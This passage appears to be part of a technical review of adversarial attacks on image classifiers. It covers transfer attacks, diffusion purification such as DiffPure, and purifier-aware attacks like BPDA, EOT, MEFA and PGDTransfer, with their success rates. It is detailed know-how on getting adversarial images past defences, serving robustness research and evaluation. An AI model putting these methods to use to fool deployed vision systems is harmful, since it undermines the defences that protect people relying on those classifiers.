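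This is weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter. Most attacks in the study transferred at almost the same rate to every network, which leaves little variation for any score to explain. Some rates are also hard to interpret, such as PGD's average of 75% when the target was a chosen label and 46% when any wrong label counted as success, even though the second task should be easier. A better test would use attacks whose success varies widely, such as BFA or OPS against transformers, and compare similarity at the layer under attack instead of averaging over whole networks.

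### Retraining the surrogate for transfer

DRA, one of the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark, deliberately changes what the surrogate responds to. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) starts from the idea that classifiers trained on the same kind of data should all fail on an image that no longer looks typical of its class. An ordinary surrogate's gradient is a poor guide to what is typical, so DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to lower the classification loss plus a penalty of the form

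$$\left\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid y) \right\rVert^2$$

The first term is the direction that makes the image more typical of class $y$ according to the surrogate, and the second is the direction that actually makes it more typical. When the two match, following the surrogate's gradient pushes the image out of its class's natural distribution.

The benchmark includes several other attacks that retrain a ResNet-50 or train a new surrogate:

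| Attack | Aim of the training | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None (ordinary ResNet-50) | 14.5% |
| MTA | Make the surrogate's adversarial examples fool other models | 20.4% |
| DSM | Imitate a trained model's full set of probabilities | 28.4% |
| MA | Match the predictions of a second, independent model | 38.4% |
| DRA | Match the gradient of the data distribution | 75.3% |

Retraining alone doesn't help much, and matching one other model's predictions helps far less than matching the data. DRA's success fits the idea that models share patterns because they learn from similar data. But an image pushed far enough from its class may also look less like that class to a person, so DRA's untargeted scores could partly reflect general damage to the images. The DRA paper also reports strong targeted results from pulling images towards the chosen class's distribution, and damage alone would not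 produce those results.

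## What diffusion purification removes, and which attacks survive it

Diffusion purification cleans the attacker's image before the target model classifies it, a step missing from most of the tests so far. It adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to gradually turn noise into realistic pictures. The defender does not have to retrain the classifier or know how the attack works.

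*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the standard version of diffusion purification. All the attacks described so far are purifier-unaware, meaning the attacker computes them on a classifier without a purifier. Most of them fail against DiffPure, but a few lose almost none of their effect.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure first shrinks the image slightly towards mid-grey and adds noise:

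$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here $x_a$ is the image as received, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for every pixel value. Time $t$ runs from 0 (the image itself) to 1 (almost pure noise). $\beta(t)$ sets how fast noise is added, and $t^*$ is the time when DiffPure stops adding it.

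The second stage goes back from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps of length $\Delta$:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\Delta\,\big[x_t + 2\,s_\theta(x_t, t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta}\; z$$

The diffusion model outputs $s_\theta(x_t, t)$, its estimate of the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. Moving the image in this direction removes noise. The $x_t$ inside the brackets undoes the shrinking, and $z$ adds a little fresh noise, so two runs on the same image give slightly different results.

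On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.15. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) gives DiffPure's step size on CIFAR-10 as 0.001. With steps of that size, $t^* = 0.15$ means 150 steps out of 1,000, each requiring a pass through the diffusion model. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

The case for adding noise rests on a theorem. Adding noise to both unaltered and adversarial images can only shrink the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. With enough noise, the two kinds of image become nearly indistinguishable. But noise also erases the picture, and with too much of it the diffusion model restores a plausible photograph of something else.

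A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the unaltered original $x$. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\; C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ do not depend on $t^*$. Nie and colleagues use this to argue for keeping $t^*$ small. However, the first term never falls, so the limit is lowest with no purification at all. It captures the cost of the noise but none of the benefit. It is also very loose. For a 256-by-256 colour image, a 16/255 perturbation has a length of at most about 56, while the middle term at $t^* = 0.15$ is already above 320.

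The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as $t^*$ rose. For one network, it fell from 91.0% at $t^* = 0.075$ to 89.0% at $t^* = 0.1$. Accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

### What the noise does to a perturbation

On the standard linear schedule, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. At step 150 ($t = 0.15$), the integral of $\beta$ is 0.239, so $\alpha$ is 0.787. The image keeps 89% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.46. A perturbation of 16/255 is 0.125 on the scale from −1 to 1, and shrinks to 0.11. The noise's standard deviation in each pixel value is therefore about four times the size of the perturbation.

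Averaging over a block of pixels can make the perturbation larger than the noise. The mean of 64 independent noise values has an eighth of their standard deviation, so over an 8-by-8 block the noise's standard deviation falls to 0.058. A perturbation that raises every pixel in the block by the same amount still averages 0.11, about twice the noise, but one that alternates between plus and minus like a chessboard averages zero. The table repeats the calculation for step 400, which one of the studies below uses.

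| | Step 150 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast the image keeps | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Perturbation of 16/255 after shrinking | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Perturbation divided by noise, one pixel value | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Perturbation divided by noise, uniform 8-by-8 block | 1.9 | 0.5 |

At step 400, even the uniform block is fainter than the noise. A patch would have to be about 31 pixels wide to stand out as clearly as one 8 pixels wide does at step 150.

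This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't by itself explain why smooth perturbations should survive better. Someone who knew to look for the chessboard could multiply the block by the same pattern of +1 and −1 before averaging, and would again get 0.11 for the perturbation and 0.058 for the noise. The noise is equally strong at every scale, so it hides coarse and fine patterns equally well.

The difference comes from what the diffusion model has learned about photographs. Suppose the average brightness of a block typically varies by 0.3 between photographs, and the strength of a chessboard pattern by only 0.01. The best linear estimate of either quantity from a noisy measurement keeps a share $s^2/(s^2 + n^2)$ of the measured value, where $s$ is the typical variation and $n$ is the noise level. With $n = 0.058$, the estimate keeps 96% of a change in brightness and 3% of a chessboard pattern.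 A real diffusion model is not linear, but it behaves similarly. It treats broad changes in brightness, which are common in photographs, as part of the picture and fine regular patterns as noise.

The calculation also assumes that the attack uses its whole budget everywhere, which real attacks don't. A perturbation that survives purification may still not fool a classifier. For example, a slightly too bright patch gets through the purifier easily, but a classifier trained on many photographs in different light may still classify the image correctly.

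### How many unaltered images the purified system gets wrong

Purification lowers accuracy even without an attack. When Nie and colleagues purified unattacked ImageNet images at $t^* = 0.15$, a ResNet-50 labelled 67.8% of them correctly, a wider ResNet 71.2% and the small transformer DeiT-S 73.6%. The error rates are therefore 26% to 32%, and an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed that often.

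These rates can't apply to the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, where I-FGSM scores only 8.7% through DiffPure. The lowest score of any untargeted attack is 8.4%, for the intermediate-level attack of Li and colleagues, so the error rate on purified unaltered images is unlikely to exceed that. The benchmark's 1,000 images are much easier than ImageNet as a whole, and an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 7% of them without a purifier. Even so, a purifier that adds so few errors may be running at a gentler setting or in front of a stronger classifier. The benchmark's evaluation settings don't specify DiffPure's noise level or the classifier used with it.

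Liu and colleagues attack by distorting the image before computing gradients. They report enlarging each image from 224 to 256 pixels, running DiffPure at step 400, shrinking the image back, and classifying it with a ResNet-101. The resizing alone may remove some fine detail. Their weakest attack has a 28.6% success rate, so the error rate without an attack could be as high as about 28.6%.

### Success rates through DiffPure

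The benchmark's success rates for attacks made on ResNet-50 at 16/255 are as follows:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 43.7% | 22.2% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 52.7% | 26.0% |
| ILPD | 87.4% | 44.6% | 28.1% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 63.2% | 42.1% |
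| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 44.3% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

The feature-level attacks lose most of their effectiveness after purification. BFA fools VGG-16 almost every time but the purified system only about a quarter of the time, and some of those errors would occur without an attack. If the purified system mislabels 8.4% of unaltered images, BFA fools it on 19% of the rest, P2FA on 15% and I-FGSM on almost none, while OPS still fools it on 88%.

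A low success rate against DiffPure can have two causes. The purifier may have removed the perturbation, or the perturbation may never have worked on the classifier behind it. Testing the same classifier with and without the purifier would separate the two. The ViT column offers a hint, because attacks that transfer well to ViT generally do well through DiffPure too. BFA and P2FA are exceptions, as each fools the purified system only about half as often as it fools ViT, whereas OPS and DRA fool it almost as often as they fool ViT.

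Shaar and colleagues' three surrogates rank in the same order for attack success through DiffPure as for transfer to ViT. Through DiffPure, BFA succeeded 39.3% of the time from ResNet-152, 26.9% from ResNet-50 (close to the benchmark's figure) and 19.6% from VGG-16. The rates for P2FA were 32.0%, 21.9% and 16.5%, in the same order. Using more CNNs at once helps less. The benchmark's basic attack on four CNNs reaches only 20.6% through DiffPure.

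Some attacks that use a transformer's features do better than BFA. The dSVA generator, which disrupts features in two self-supervised ViTs, scores 46.9%. Of the attacks made using an ordinary ViT, LL2S scores 57.4%, while TGR, ATT, FPR and FDAP score between 24% and 34%.

OPS does not reach 88.9% in every set-up. Liu and colleagues measured 31.6% for OPS against their version of DiffPure, where their own attack did best at 47.6%. They made the images on Inception-v3 and gave each attack 21 altered copies per step. Much of the drop probably comes from OPS being weaker in this set-up, because the same images fooled a ViT without purification only 42.8% of the time. The heavier purification noise may account for some of the rest.

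The results of Liu and colleagues are hard to interpret because they don't show how often the purified system mislabels unaltered images. If it never does, OPS fools it 31.6% of the time. If it mislabels 28.6% of them, the most their results allow, OPS fools it on only 4% of the images it would otherwise label correctly, and their own attack fools it on 27%. Purifying and classifying the unaltered images once would show which case is closer to the truth.

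### Whether smooth perturbations survive better

TIM is MI-FGSM with each gradient blurred, so comparing the two is the benchmark's cleanest test of how smoothness affects an attack's success. Both attacks fool VGG-16 57.9% of the time, but after DiffPure, TIM succeeds 32.3% of the time and MI-FGSM 13.3%.

PI-FGSM shows the same pattern with a different method. When a pixel value reaches its limit, the attack spreads the excess step over the surrounding area, which produces patches instead of isolated dots. It scores 16.3% on ViT and 38.3% through DiffPure. MFI, which mixes fine detail from other pictures into the image while computing gradients, scores 45.0% on ViT and 46.5% through DiffPure. Its gradients can't depend much on the image's own fine detail, which may push it towards coarser patterns, but the benchmark does not measure this.

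Smoothness can't fully explain which attacks survive purification, because single-step FGSM survives slightly more often than MI-FGSM without smoothing its gradient. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed, while iterative attacks often end up below that limit. Larger perturbations are harder for the added noise to mask at any spatial scale.

OPS suggests that tolerance to noise also helps an attack survive purification. Its altered copies carry random perturbations, so a pattern that fails under noise contributes little to the average gradient. This is similar to adding noise as DiffPure does in its first stage, but without using a purifier. Results on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common prediction, fit this explanation. OPS scores 69.4% against this defence and DRA 85.7%, while no other untargeted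 attack in the benchmark exceeds 45%.

The targeted results support the same conclusion. L2T's targeted success falls from 41.5% on the benchmark's ViT to 2.9% through DiffPure, while OPS's rises from 13.0% to 39.1%. Since general damage rarely produces a chosen label, OPS must be adding patterns that the diffusion model keeps as part of the picture. Oddly, targeted OPS succeeds more often against the purified system than against the bare VGG-16, where it scores 19.7%. This could be because the classifier behind the purifier closely resembles the surrogate, or because the purifier strips away competing detail.

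### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues based their Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) on the idea that coarse perturbations transfer better. LTA uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The encoder compresses a 256-by-256 image into a latent code, a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers in each cell, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. LTA changes this code instead of adjusting pixels directly. Each cell corresponds to an 8-by-8 block of pixels, so changing one tends to produce a broad, smooth alteration.

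Starting from the original image's code, LTA searches for a code $z$ that minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tau(\mathrm{Dec}(z))), y\big)\Big] + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\big(0,\; |x^{adv}_i - x_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

The first part raises the surrogate's loss on the decoded image, averaged over random resizing and cropping $\tau$. The second part penalizes pixel values that change by more than $\varepsilon = 16/255$, averaged over all $d$ pixel values. The attack takes 150 steps, each using four random versions of the image, and slightly blurs the change to the code every ten steps.

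Using adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50, LTA scores 63.9% after DiffPure purification and 71.3% on ViT-B/16. The highest scores among the seven other attacks Shaar and colleagues tested are 35.5% and 49.5%. They attribute LTA's higher scores to its perturbations, which were coarser than those of the other seven attacks.

But LTA does not keep to the perturbation limit that most competing attacks obey. It only adds a small penalty for exceeding it. With $\lambda$ set to 10, the penalty would be 0.63 if every pixel value exceeded the limit by 16/255. Cutting the correct label's probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the loss by 2.3, so the attack gains more by exceeding the limit than it loses to the penalty. When Shaar and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 4/255 to 32/255, average success on undefended models stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%, which suggests that the limit had little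 effect.

Their image-quality figures confirm the overshoot. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images through the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between their pixel values:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}$$

with pixel values between 0 and 1. If no value changes by more than 16/255, the RMS difference can't exceed 16/255 either, and the PSNR is at least 24.05 decibels. LTA's average is 22.26. The table converts each attack's average PSNR back into a typical change. The last column gives the share of images that people in the small study described earlier took for originals, where Shaar and colleagues tested it.

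| Attack, from ResNet-50 | DiffPure | ViT-B/16 | PSNR | Typical change | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 21.9% | 39.4% | 26.92 dB | 11.5/255 | 11.5% |
| BFA | 26.9% | 49.5% | 26.88 dB | 11.5/255 | not tested |
| ILPD | 29.4% | 46.1% | 25.01 dB | 14.3/255 | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 35.5% | 29.4% | 23.31 dB | 17.4/255 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 63.9% | 71.3% | 22.26 dB | 19.7/255 | 19.0% |

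LTA typically changes pixel values about 1.7 times as much as BFA does, so the two aren't directly comparable. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA's success through DiffPure rises to 88.1%, but its typical pixel change also rises, to about 29/255. Larger and coarser perturbations are more likely to survive the noise, but these results can't separate the effects of size and coarseness.

Part of the difference between LTA's images and the originals comes from encoding and decoding. These steps alone give a PSNR of 25.98 dB (a typical change of 12.8/255) and fool the undefended models on only 10.2% of images. If this error and the attack's changes are independent, the attack accounts for about 15/255, which is still more than BFA uses. But people took LTA's images for originals slightly more often than P2FA's, so those two attacks are similarly visible.

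Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty because clipping pixels during the search and then re-encoding the image would disturb the latent code. They could still clip the finished image once, to within 16/255 of the original, and test the clipped version. The resulting rate would be directly comparable with BFA's.

The LTA comparison omits OPS, whose success rates in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are higher than those reported for LTA against both DiffPure and ViT, with a perturbation budget of only 16/255. Comparing the two studies is reasonable because their DiffPure results agree to within about 1.3 percentage points on the attacks in the table that both tested. If the comparison holds, an attack needs neither a latent code nor a relaxed budget to survive DiffPure.

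### DiffAttack

DiffAttack uses the diffusion process itself as well as the autoencoder. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) reasoned that an image produced by one diffusion model should lose little when another purifies it.

The attack first runs Stable Diffusion's denoising backwards for five of its 20 steps, which turns the photograph into a partly noisy latent code. It then adjusts this code over 30 iterations, denoising it into an image each time, with no limit on pixel changes. The objective has three parts. The first raises the surrogate's classification loss. The second evens out the attention maps that link the name of the correct class to regions of the image, so that the diffusion model no longer locates the object. The third keeps a different set of attention maps close to their original values, which preserves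 the picture's layout.

The part of the attack that misleads the diffusion model improves transfer only slightly. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, unseen classifiers averaged 66.5% accuracy without it and 65.4% with it.

To test DiffAttack against DiffPure, Chen and colleagues used Inception-v3 both to make the images and to classify them after purification. The test therefore measures what the purifier removes, without the complication of transfer. They report how much accuracy purification restores, and DiffAttack comes out best because it restores the least, 13.9 percentage points. But the attacks start from different levels, so what matters is how many images remain mislabelled:

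| Attack | Mislabelled before purification | Accuracy restored, points | Mislabelled after purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 92.3% | 55.9 | 36.4% |
| TIM | 99.9% | 55.5 | 44.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 38.4 | 61.6% |
| NCF | 82.6% | 14.8 | 67.8% |
| DiffAttack | 86.1% | 13.9 | 72.2% |
| PI-FGSM | 100.0% | 21.5 | 78.5% |

By this measure PI-FGSM does better than DiffAttack. PerC-AL makes barely visible colour changes that have almost no effect on other classifiers, so most of its 36.4% is probably ordinary error. Inception-v3 misclassifies 19.5% of these images before any attack or purification. Even if ordinary error is as high as 36.4%, PI-FGSM fools the purified classifier on 66% of the remaining images, DiffAttack on 56% and MI-FGSM on 40%. An attacker who knows the classifier can therefore fool it on many images despite DiffPure, without tailoring the attack to the purifier.

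NCF recolours parts of the image, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't defend against colour changes. NCF's high score fits this weakness. A recoloured region is a very coarse perturbation, and it may look natural.

TIM is the exception, doing worse than MI-FGSM in this test but better in the benchmark. Although its result here seems to count against smoothness, the benchmark gives a fairer comparison of the two attacks because this test uses a version of TIM that is much weaker in general. Images made with this version on Inception-v3 leave VGG-19 with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for MI-FGSM, whereas in the benchmark the two attacks transfer about equally well to CNNs.

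DiffAttack's advantage shrinks when its images also have to transfer to another classifier. In the benchmark, its images crafted on ResNet-50 score 34.3% through DiffPure, more than BFA but well below L2T, MEF and OPS, all of which stay within the pixel limit. They fool the undefended VGG-16 only 51.3% of the time. Shaar and colleagues timed eight attacks, and DiffAttack was the slowest at 68 seconds per image, against 38 for LTA and two for BFA. The extra time mostly improves how the images look, and people took more than half of them for originals.

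## Attacks computed through a purifier

OPS gets past DiffPure on most images without using a purifier, apparently because its perturbations happen to tolerate added noise. A purifier-aware attack computes gradients through both the purifier and the classifier, so it searches specifically for perturbations that still work after purification.

Let $g$ be the purifier, $f$ the classifier and $\omega$ the random noise of one purification run. The attack looks for an image within the perturbation budget that maximises the average loss after purification:

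$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x^{adv};\omega)),\,y\big)\right]$$

An attacker who has the defender's purifier and classifier can compute a white-box attack through both. An attacker without the purifier can use a substitute and rely on the resulting adversarial examples to transfer.

### Getting a gradient through a purifier

Computing a gradient through a network normally means keeping every layer's activations in memory. DiffPure runs a large network a hundred times or more in a row, so the memory needed grows with every step. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), Du, Hill and Cai tested a purifier that cleans an image in up to 1,500 small steps. They report that the ordinary method ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps, even for one tiny CIFAR-10 image.

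Randomness is the other difficulty. DiffPure draws fresh noise each time, so a gradient from one run describes a purifier that the image will never meet again. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $K$ runs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x;\omega_k)),\,y\big)$$

If four runs give gradients of +3, −1, +2 and 0 for one pixel value, the average is +1 and the attack raises the value. An attack that used only the second run would lower it.

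Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids the memory problem by running the real purifier forwards but replacing it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. The replacement is usually the identity, which assumes that the purified image changes exactly as the input does. This works well for a light blur, but not for a diffusion model. In the linear example from the previous section, denoising kept 96% of a change in a block's brightness and 3% of a chessboard pattern. Suppose that one unit of brightness in the purified image raises the loss by 1, one unit of chessboard raises it by 5, and the attacker can add one unit of either to the input. An attacker using BPDA would add the chessboard, which raises the loss by only 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. The exact gradient would lead the attacker to change the brightness instead, raising the loss by 0.96.

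Du and colleagues compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. On the forward pass, their method saves only the image and the noise at each step and discards the network's activations. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time with the same noise and applying the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t-\Delta}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_{t-\Delta}}{\partial x_t}$$

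Graphics memory then stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, and the computing time roughly doubles.

### How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

Papers on purifiers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that the system still labels correctly under attack. It equals 100% minus the attack success rate. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but gives only approximate gradients. In 2023, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* lowered the figure to 46.84% by using PGD with EOT.

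Du and colleagues lowered it again, to 42.75%. They attacked 510 images for 100 steps each, averaging every gradient over 20 purification runs. They then scored each finished image by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 fresh runs, and scored other attacks on DiffPure in the same way:

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity approximation | 93.72% | 86.08% |
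| DiffAttack (Kang, Song and Li) | Adjoint method, with an extra loss | 93.33% | 61.57% |
| Surrogate process | Fewer, longer denoising steps | 87.06% | 50.59% |
| MEFA | Exact, by checkpointing | 93.33% | 42.75% |

This DiffAttack is a method for evaluating purifiers and is unrelated to the attack of the same name by Chen and colleagues. It adds a loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images away from what they would normally be.

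Mistakes that the purified system makes without an attack account for little of the drop in accuracy. MEFA fools the system on 54% of the images that the system would otherwise label correctly, compared with about 21% for the attack in the original DiffPure paper. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, an attack using exact gradients reduced a purified ResNet-50's accuracy to 22% in a test of only 100 images. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%.

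How an evaluator scores a random defence can matter as much as the gradients. DiffAttack's own paper reported 46.88% robust accuracy, well below the 61.57% that Du and colleagues measured. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time any purification run gives a wrong label. If each run had a 5% chance of mislabelling an unaltered image, an attack that checked one run at each of 100 steps would "succeed" on 99% of images without changing them.

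Averaging over many runs works like a majority vote. If a single run labels an image correctly 60% of the time, a vote of 50 runs is right about 90% of the time. If single runs are usually wrong, the vote is almost always wrong. Averaging therefore makes a strong attack look stronger and a weak one look weaker. Averaging lowered accuracy under MEFA from 45.69% to 42.75% but raised it under DiffAttack from 55.49% to 61.57%.

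An attack that uses exact gradients can also be a poor test. The 1,500-step purifier cleans an image by following the gradient of an energy-based model, a network that scores how realistic an image is. Differentiating through those steps requires the network's second derivatives. In the original model these are zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's and carries no information about what the purifier does. Du and colleagues retrained the model with smooth activations. This version's accuracy was 49.80% under the BPDA attack and 6.08% under the exact-gradient attack.

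### Randomness and compression

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves adversarial images further from their originals, so its remaining robustness isn't explained by moving them back. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. Purification also made the images look less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity.

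Liu and Wei instead attribute the robustness to randomness and compression. To separate the two, they fixed the random numbers so that the purifier added the same noise during the attack and the test. At 8/255, this cut robust accuracy under PGD from 71.9% to 23.7%. When the noise varied, EOT lowered accuracy only to 59.3%.

Knowing the noise helps the attacker so much because the noise largely determines the purified image. The purifier's changes to the same image under different noise had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.93 for slightly different versions of the image under the same noise. Perturbations optimised for two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given set to 0.17. Liu and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimises for the average of many runs but is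 tested on a single run.

This objection is weaker for the 42.75% from MEFA, since Du and colleagues also test the average of many runs. The 23.7% also does not show what happens when a defender keeps the noise secret. But an attacker who can resubmit an image may not need to know the noise, because an image that fools 30% of runs will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. Averaging 50 runs would largely prevent this, but the defender would have to purify every image 50 times.

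The robustness that remains when the noise is fixed comes from compression. For given noise, the purifier turns nearby images into images that are even closer together. Liu and Wei measure this with the compression rate:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert g(x+\eta;\omega) - g(x;\omega)\rVert}{\lVert \eta \rVert}$$

where $\eta$ is a small random perturbation. If the rate is 0.23, a perturbation reaches the classifier at less than a quarter of its original length. Liu and Wei also measured how large a perturbation has to be to fool the classifier on each purified image. Combining the two gives a prediction of robust accuracy that requires no attack on the purifier:

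| Purifier, fixed noise | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM (no noise during denoising) | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| DDPM (standard diffusion) | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The last two predictions are too high, perhaps because the rate is an average over random directions, while an attacker can search for directions that the purifier compresses less. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that these directions are changes common in natural images, like the brightness changes in the earlier example.

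### Transfer from one purifier to another

The white-box attacks require the defender's purifier, but PGDTransfer, the attack in the July 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, does not. It is ordinary PGD with EOT, computed through a stand-in purifier that adds the same amount of noise as DiffPure but removes it in three long steps instead of many short ones. The attack takes 40 steps at a budget of 4/255, averages five runs at each step, and never queries the purifier under test.

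The table shows how often a ResNet-50 behind each purifier mislabelled images in a set of 500. The last two columns give PGDTransfer's results with the diffusion stand-in and with a Gaussian blur instead.

| Purifier | No attack | Plain PGD | BPDA with EOT | PGDTransfer, diffusion | PGDTransfer, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% | 72.4% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 99.8% |
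| Gaussian blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% | 39.4% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% | 54.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% | 7.8% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% | 10.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% | 16.2% |

The DiffPure system mislabels 4.8% of images without an attack and only 6.0% under plain PGD. Of the images it labels correctly without an attack, PGD makes it mislabel about 1% and PGDTransfer about 62%. Even at this small perturbation budget, an attacker can defeat DiffPure on most images without using it to compute the attack.

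The study's headline average of 80.4% covers the eight purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. The eight purifiers alone average 79.5%. The five based on diffusion average 72.6%, which is how often a defender who switched among them at random would be fooled.

General damage to the images does not explain these results. At a budget of 16/255, the targeted success rate through DiffPure was 66.0% for PGDTransfer, 8.3% for BPDA and 0% for plain PGD. Untargeted PGDTransfer at the same budget fooled every system on every image.

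The choice of stand-in matters more than the details of the attack. Computing PGDTransfer through a Gaussian blur leaves it almost useless against DiffPure. With the diffusion stand-in, other purifier-aware attacks also do well:

| Attack through the diffusion stand-in | Main difference from PGDTransfer | DiffPure | Average, nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffHammer | Replaces EOT with a different way of combining runs | 47.2% | 64.5% |
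| DiffPGD | Uses a single run per step | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| DiffBreak | Limits visible difference, not pixel change | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| DiffAttack (Kang, Song and Li) | Adds a loss on intermediate images | 60.0% | 76.8% |
| PGDTransfer | – | 63.6% | 80.4% |

These rankings are weak evidence of how the attacks would compare if they had full access to the target's purifier, because all of them had to use the three-step stand-in and DiffBreak also faced a different kind of limit. The clearest finding is that averaging over more runs helps. Raising the number of runs per step from one to five increased PGDTransfer's success through DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%. Ten runs gave 67.4% but took about nine times as long as five.

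Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap in the purifiers' sensitivity maps. Some of the diffusion purifiers may also use the same trained diffusion model as the stand-in, which could contribute to the transfer, but the listed settings do not identify the models. If the models are the same, the tests show transfer between different ways of running one model, a weaker result than transfer between independently trained purifiers.

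The main limitation of the study is that the attacker has the defender's classifier, since every system, including the surrogate, uses the same ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of the purifier. They point out that sharing a classifier is not enough for transfer, because the blur stand-in shares it too and still fails against DiffPure. But sharing it may be necessary, because images made on a bare ResNet-50 at 4/255 rarely fool even a bare ViT-B. The study does not show whether an attack at this budget can transfer to a new purifier and a new architecture together. Running the existing adversarial images through DiffPure and then a ViT would test this without computing new attacks.

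### Newer purifiers and their tests

Defenders have responded with purifiers that score higher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table compares their reported results with MEFA's figure for DiffPure. All the tests use gradients averaged over 20 runs.

| Purifier | Attack steps | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, tested with MEFA | 100 | 510 | 42.75% |
| ADBM | 200 | 512 | 47.70% |
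| NADD | 200 | 512 | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 200 | 512 | 62.13% |

The ADBM figure comes from the comparison in Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), *AMRM-Pure*, and was measured with a larger classifier than the other figures. ADBM fine-tunes the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. DiffPure scores 42.20% in the same comparison, about five points lower than ADBM.

AMRM-Pure relies on a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. Adversarial perturbations disturb the model's attention between patches and make its reconstructions worse. The purifier therefore adjusts the image in small steps that lower the reconstruction loss:

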